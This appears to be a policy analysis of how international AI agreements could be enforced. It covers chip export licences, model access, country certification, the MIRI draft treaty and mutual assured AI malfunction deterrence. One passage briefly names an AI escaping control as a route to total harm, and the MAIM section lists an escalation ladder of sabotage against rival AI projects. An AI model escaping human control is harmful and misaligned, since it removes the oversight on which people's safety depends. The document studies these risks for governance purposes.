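William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed a similar remedy for global warming in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. If joining costs a country $8 billion a year and each percentage point of tariff costs it $3 billion, a tariff of about 2.7% is enough to persuade it to join. If only half of its customers are members, the tariff has to be about 5.3%.

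In Nordhaus's simulations, clubs without penalties lasted only if they asked for small cuts in emissions, but modest tariffs could hold together a large club with much deeper cuts. Very high carbon prices were harder to sustain. A small tariff can also benefit the countries that charge it, which makes the threat to impose it believable. However, outsiders might retaliate with their own tariffs, and governments would have to change international trade law. No group of countries has tried the scheme. The G7 founded the Climate Club in 2022, but it charges no such tariff.

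### Where AI is different

The makers of ozone-damaging chemicals could sell substitutes, but an AI developer that accepts a limit on capability has nothing equivalent to sell, because its customers want capability.

Leaving an AI agreement may be much more rewarding than leaving the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. An American government estimate from the 1980s found that giving up those chemicals would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country followed. A government that breaks an AI limit may hope for military dominance, and a tariff of a few per cent won't outweigh that.

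An outsider to an AI agreement could also do more damage than an outsider to the ozone treaty. A country that makes 5% of the world's ozone-damaging chemicals does roughly 5% of the harm, so a treaty that covers the other 95% is a success. But an AI that escapes control could cause total harm even if only one outsider builds it.

The states that matter most for AI are the hardest to exclude from trade. Members of a climate or ozone club could do without most outsiders' goods, but many countries could not give up trade with either the United States or China, and few could give up trade with both. The comparison with these clubs therefore works best for middle-sized states that might host a developer or a large data centre, and worst for the two leading powers.

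### Chips and export licences

A supplier's power over a customer depends on how much more the customer values its product than the best substitute. If American chips are worth 10 to a country and the best alternative is worth 6, the country would lose 4 by being cut off. If the alternative improved to 9, the country would lose only 1.

Control over the supply of chips is currently the strongest means of securing compliance. The United States shares this control with Taiwan and the Netherlands, because the American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, Taiwan has the factories that make them, and the Netherlands supplies the machines those factories use. It is effective against almost every country that wants large data centres, including China.

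The United States has not been consistent in using access to chips as an inducement. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The terms did not include a safety measure. Reuters reported the next month that Chinese authorities had at first told customs agents to keep the chips out. A government that wants to become independent of a supplier may turn down even what its own companies want to buy, so chips are a weaker inducement than their price suggests.

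The United States then tightened its policy. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to American AI chips on 16 November, just as Trump began his trip to meet Xi, and Trump often takes such action before their meetings. Under the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence for the chips it will use to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need licences, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

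At the speed assumed earlier for inspections, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company below the limit can therefore use such a data centre to serve customers but not to train a frontier model. The department also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, which would make the export control more like Nordhaus's tariff.

The rule responds to Chinese companies' widespread access to advanced AI chips despite US export controls. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A former OpenAI researcher claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the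 United States bars them from buying. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) adds that Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, has served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia.

Controls also encourage the customer to build a substitute. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published in the state-run Global Times, Tao (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who conceded that tighter rules could partly limit access to advanced computing, but said that demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Tao also cites a CNBC report that tighter controls could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. Both predictions could be right, since a restriction can hurt in the first few years and have less effect later.

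### Access to models and shared benefits

The United States can also cut off foreign users from its leading models, as it briefly did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A cutoff works quickly and needs no customs enforcement, but it mainly affects allies and neutral countries whose businesses rely on American models, because China already has its own.

Access to models probably loses its value as leverage faster than chip supply does. Some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can take back. Rivals can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Even a short suspension of access gives foreign customers a reason to keep a second supplier.

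An agreement can attract members by sharing benefits with them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five arms and export agreements and find that two of their organisations help members use the technology peacefully. The IAEA supports nuclear power, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons trains specialists in chemical safety. An AI agreement could offer computing time, medical models or help with cyber defence. This would appeal most to governments with no frontier developer, which would give up little by accepting a limit on frontier training.

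Help given to countries for joining an agreement can spread the danger that the agreement is meant to contain. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. The form of the help therefore matters. A country that receives 10,000 chips can keep them after it leaves. If it receives computing time in a data centre abroad, the other members can cut off its access, but it has to trust them not to do so over an unrelated dispute.

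### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would combine several of these measures. It would judge states and leave each state to regulate its own companies.

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each state puts them into law, for example by licensing frontier developers, training runs above 10²⁴ operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
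3. The organisation audits the state and certifies it if its laws and its enforcement are good enough. It can inspect companies on behalf of states that can't afford a regulator.
4. Certified states refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain is in an uncertified state. They can also refuse to export chips and models there.

Aviation already works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If the US aviation authority finds that a country falls short of international standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. Ports can detain ships from countries that fail their audits. Trager and colleagues also cite research that found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

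Punishing outsiders also has a free-rider problem, because each member would rather leave it to the others to give up trade with the offender. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should lose its certificate if it doesn't enforce the trade restrictions. A member that kept buying from an outsider would then become an outsider too. They concede that this version would be harder to launch and could break down if a few large markets left, since the remaining members would have to choose between trading with those markets and staying in the organisation.

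Software is also harder to control than physical goods, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Officials can see an airliner when it lands, but not software that arrives over the internet. An uncertified model may have helped to design a car or write its software without leaving any trace in the car. Trager and colleagues also leave out military AI, so a government could avoid the standards by moving a project to its defence ministry.

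| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it moves most | How it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips and licences** | the United States, with Taiwan and the Netherlands | states building large data centres, including China | smuggling, remote access, Chinese chips |
| **Access to leading models** | the United States and its developers | allies and neutral states | open-weight models, distillation, second suppliers |
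| **Shared benefits** | states with frontier developers | states without them | recipients keep what they have learned or received |
| **Certification** | any group of states with large markets | states that export AI products | untraceable software, departure of a large market |

### Chips in return for safety

The United States could offer to ease its chip export controls, its strongest source of leverage, if China adopts stricter AI safety measures. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, rejects any such deal in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He says that at the two governments' 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. He would keep export controls out of the talks and discuss only extreme risks, starting with how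 to test for them. He thinks this could work because China has begun to invest more in safety and so has its own reasons to take part.

The best argument for easing the chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint is that the controls are losing value. If Chinese factories will make good enough chips in five years, the United States can get more for easing the controls now than it could then. A trade would also give China something in return, which matters to Chinese scholars such as Cai Cuihong, who insists on reciprocity.

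If China received chips in exchange for promising safety measures, it could dismiss its inspectors after a year and keep the chips. The additional chips would also give the United States less time to respond if China broke the agreement. In Gan's model, an agreement can't start if the follower has as much computing power as the leader and monitoring costs what Gan assumes. Trading chips for safety measures could therefore weaken the conditions that allow a later limit to last.

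The risk would be smaller if the United States released chips every three months, each time after inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping its side of the agreement. If China then broke the agreement, the United States would have supplied only the latest batch without getting compliance in return, but China would still have all the earlier batches. Rented computing power in a third country would be easier to withdraw, although Washington restricted that arrangement in November.

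It is not clear that Beijing would accept any version. Singer's account suggests that in 2024 it wanted the controls lifted, but not that it would have let inspectors in in return. The analysts in the Global Times expect Chinese industry to outgrow the controls. If the government agrees with them, it has little reason to accept lasting obligations in exchange for relief.

### What happened to states that broke arms agreements

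Wasil and colleagues examine a suspected or proven violation of each agreement they study. The table covers the nuclear, chemical and biological cases.

| State | Breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union** | secret biological weapons programme, 1973–1991 | the convention had no inspectors and no penalty of its own |
| **Iran** | secret nuclear programme, exposed in 2002 | UN sanctions, then a deal in 2015 to lift them |
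| **Syria** | used chemical weapons after joining the ban in 2013 | lost some rights as a member in 2021 |
| **Russia** | suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 | the United States revoked its inspectors' visas |
| **Russia** | used chemical weapons in Ukraine, according to the United States | lost its seat on the chemical weapons organisation's council; American sanctions |

Even a large weapons programme can stay hidden. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people but remained secret until a scientist defected to Britain in 1989. An opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme.

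Like the IAEA, the chemical weapons organisation leaves heavy penalties to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision. The Council could punish Iran because none of the five used its veto. Russia used its veto to protect Syria, so Syria went largely unpunished. Bashar al-Assad's government was overthrown in December 2024 by rebels in a civil war, not by Council penalties.

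Russia could also have vetoed any penalty against itself, so other governments had to act on their own. Under New START, the United States responded in kind by stopping Russian inspections, though both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Even a minor rule can protect a member from penalties. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and related technology, decides by consensus and has no way to expel a member. When Russia blocked updates to the list of controlled goods, other members had to impose new controls outside the arrangement.

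If an AI agreement relied on the Security Council to punish violations, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself. The main penalty against either would be action by the other alone, such as withholding chips or restarting its own development. But Wasil and colleagues chose cases in which somebody was thought to have broken the rules, so their study can't show how many governments the threat of penalties deterred.

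Iran's case also shows that promised rewards can be withdrawn. Under the nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then gradually stopped complying too. Any government offered chips or access to models by one American president has to consider whether the next will keep the bargain.

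### A draft treaty backed by force

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until the world knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council and would at first be the Council's only members. A technical body would propose changes to the rules, and any Council member could veto a change.

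| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² operations** | no approval needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴** | approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| **Above 10²⁴** | banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, though people could still use existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach the ban's threshold.

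The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues accept that this is controversial, but think a halt would fail within a few years without it. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 41 in five years, too few for inspectors to find.

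States outside the agreement could not get AI chips or the equipment to make them. Member states could run existing models and would share in other benefits. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is a special problem because China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest the arrangement already used for nuclear energy, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a member of the treaty.

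A suspected violator would first have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection within 24 hours and, if it found a violation, demand that the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

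This plan deals with the free-rider problem more fully than any of the others for small and middle-sized states, since a free rider among them would lose its chips and face overwhelming force. It is weakest against China and the United States, the two states it depends on. The Council acts by consensus, and the article that sets it up makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either state could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Only the Protective Actions can be taken without the Council's prior approval, so the remaining response to a breach by either state would be to attack a nuclear power.

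The draft also treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a country that trained a large medical model without permission could expose itself to attack. Scher and colleagues justify early strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not count a training run as an armed attack.

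In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object to simpler pauses than the one in the MIRI draft. They argue that armies want exactly the capabilities a pause would forbid, that nobody could check compliance, and that states break treaties that aren't enforced. The MIRI draft includes enforcement and detailed plans for checking compliance, but it doesn't overcome the objection about what armies want. Scher and colleagues also admit that there is no political will for their agreement yet. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures.

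### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states can hold each other back without a formal agreement. A state that tried to gain lasting dominance through AI would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of its AI or lost it, so its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

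The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centres from attack. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, could cost several hundred billion dollars and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder known, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre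 that only serves customers.

This would apply even to the powers that are hardest to punish under a treaty. It would also slow both sides down, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, whereas a race speeds them up. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it will be carried out. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm from a war at 1,000. If a missile strike would certainly stop the rival's project but carries a 5% chance of war, the strike is worth ordering only when the project has more than a 50% chance of leading to dominance. If secret sabotage would work equally well and carries a 0.5% chance of war, that threshold falls to 5%.

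Deterrence therefore depends on the options short of missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that AI-assisted surveillance could make secret sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only missiles would be left, a situation they call dangerously unstable. In the example, a rival could then advance until it had an even chance of dominance before anyone had reason to stop it, and stopping it would risk war.

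Stability also requires each side to be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Secrecy makes this hard. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training often fails on its own, which helps to hide sabotage. But a government that can't tell sabotage from an ordinary failure may not learn that it should stop, or may retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

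MAIM also has no ban on research like the one in the MIRI draft. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a project that now fills a data centre could fit in a single room within five years, and spies might not be able to find it.
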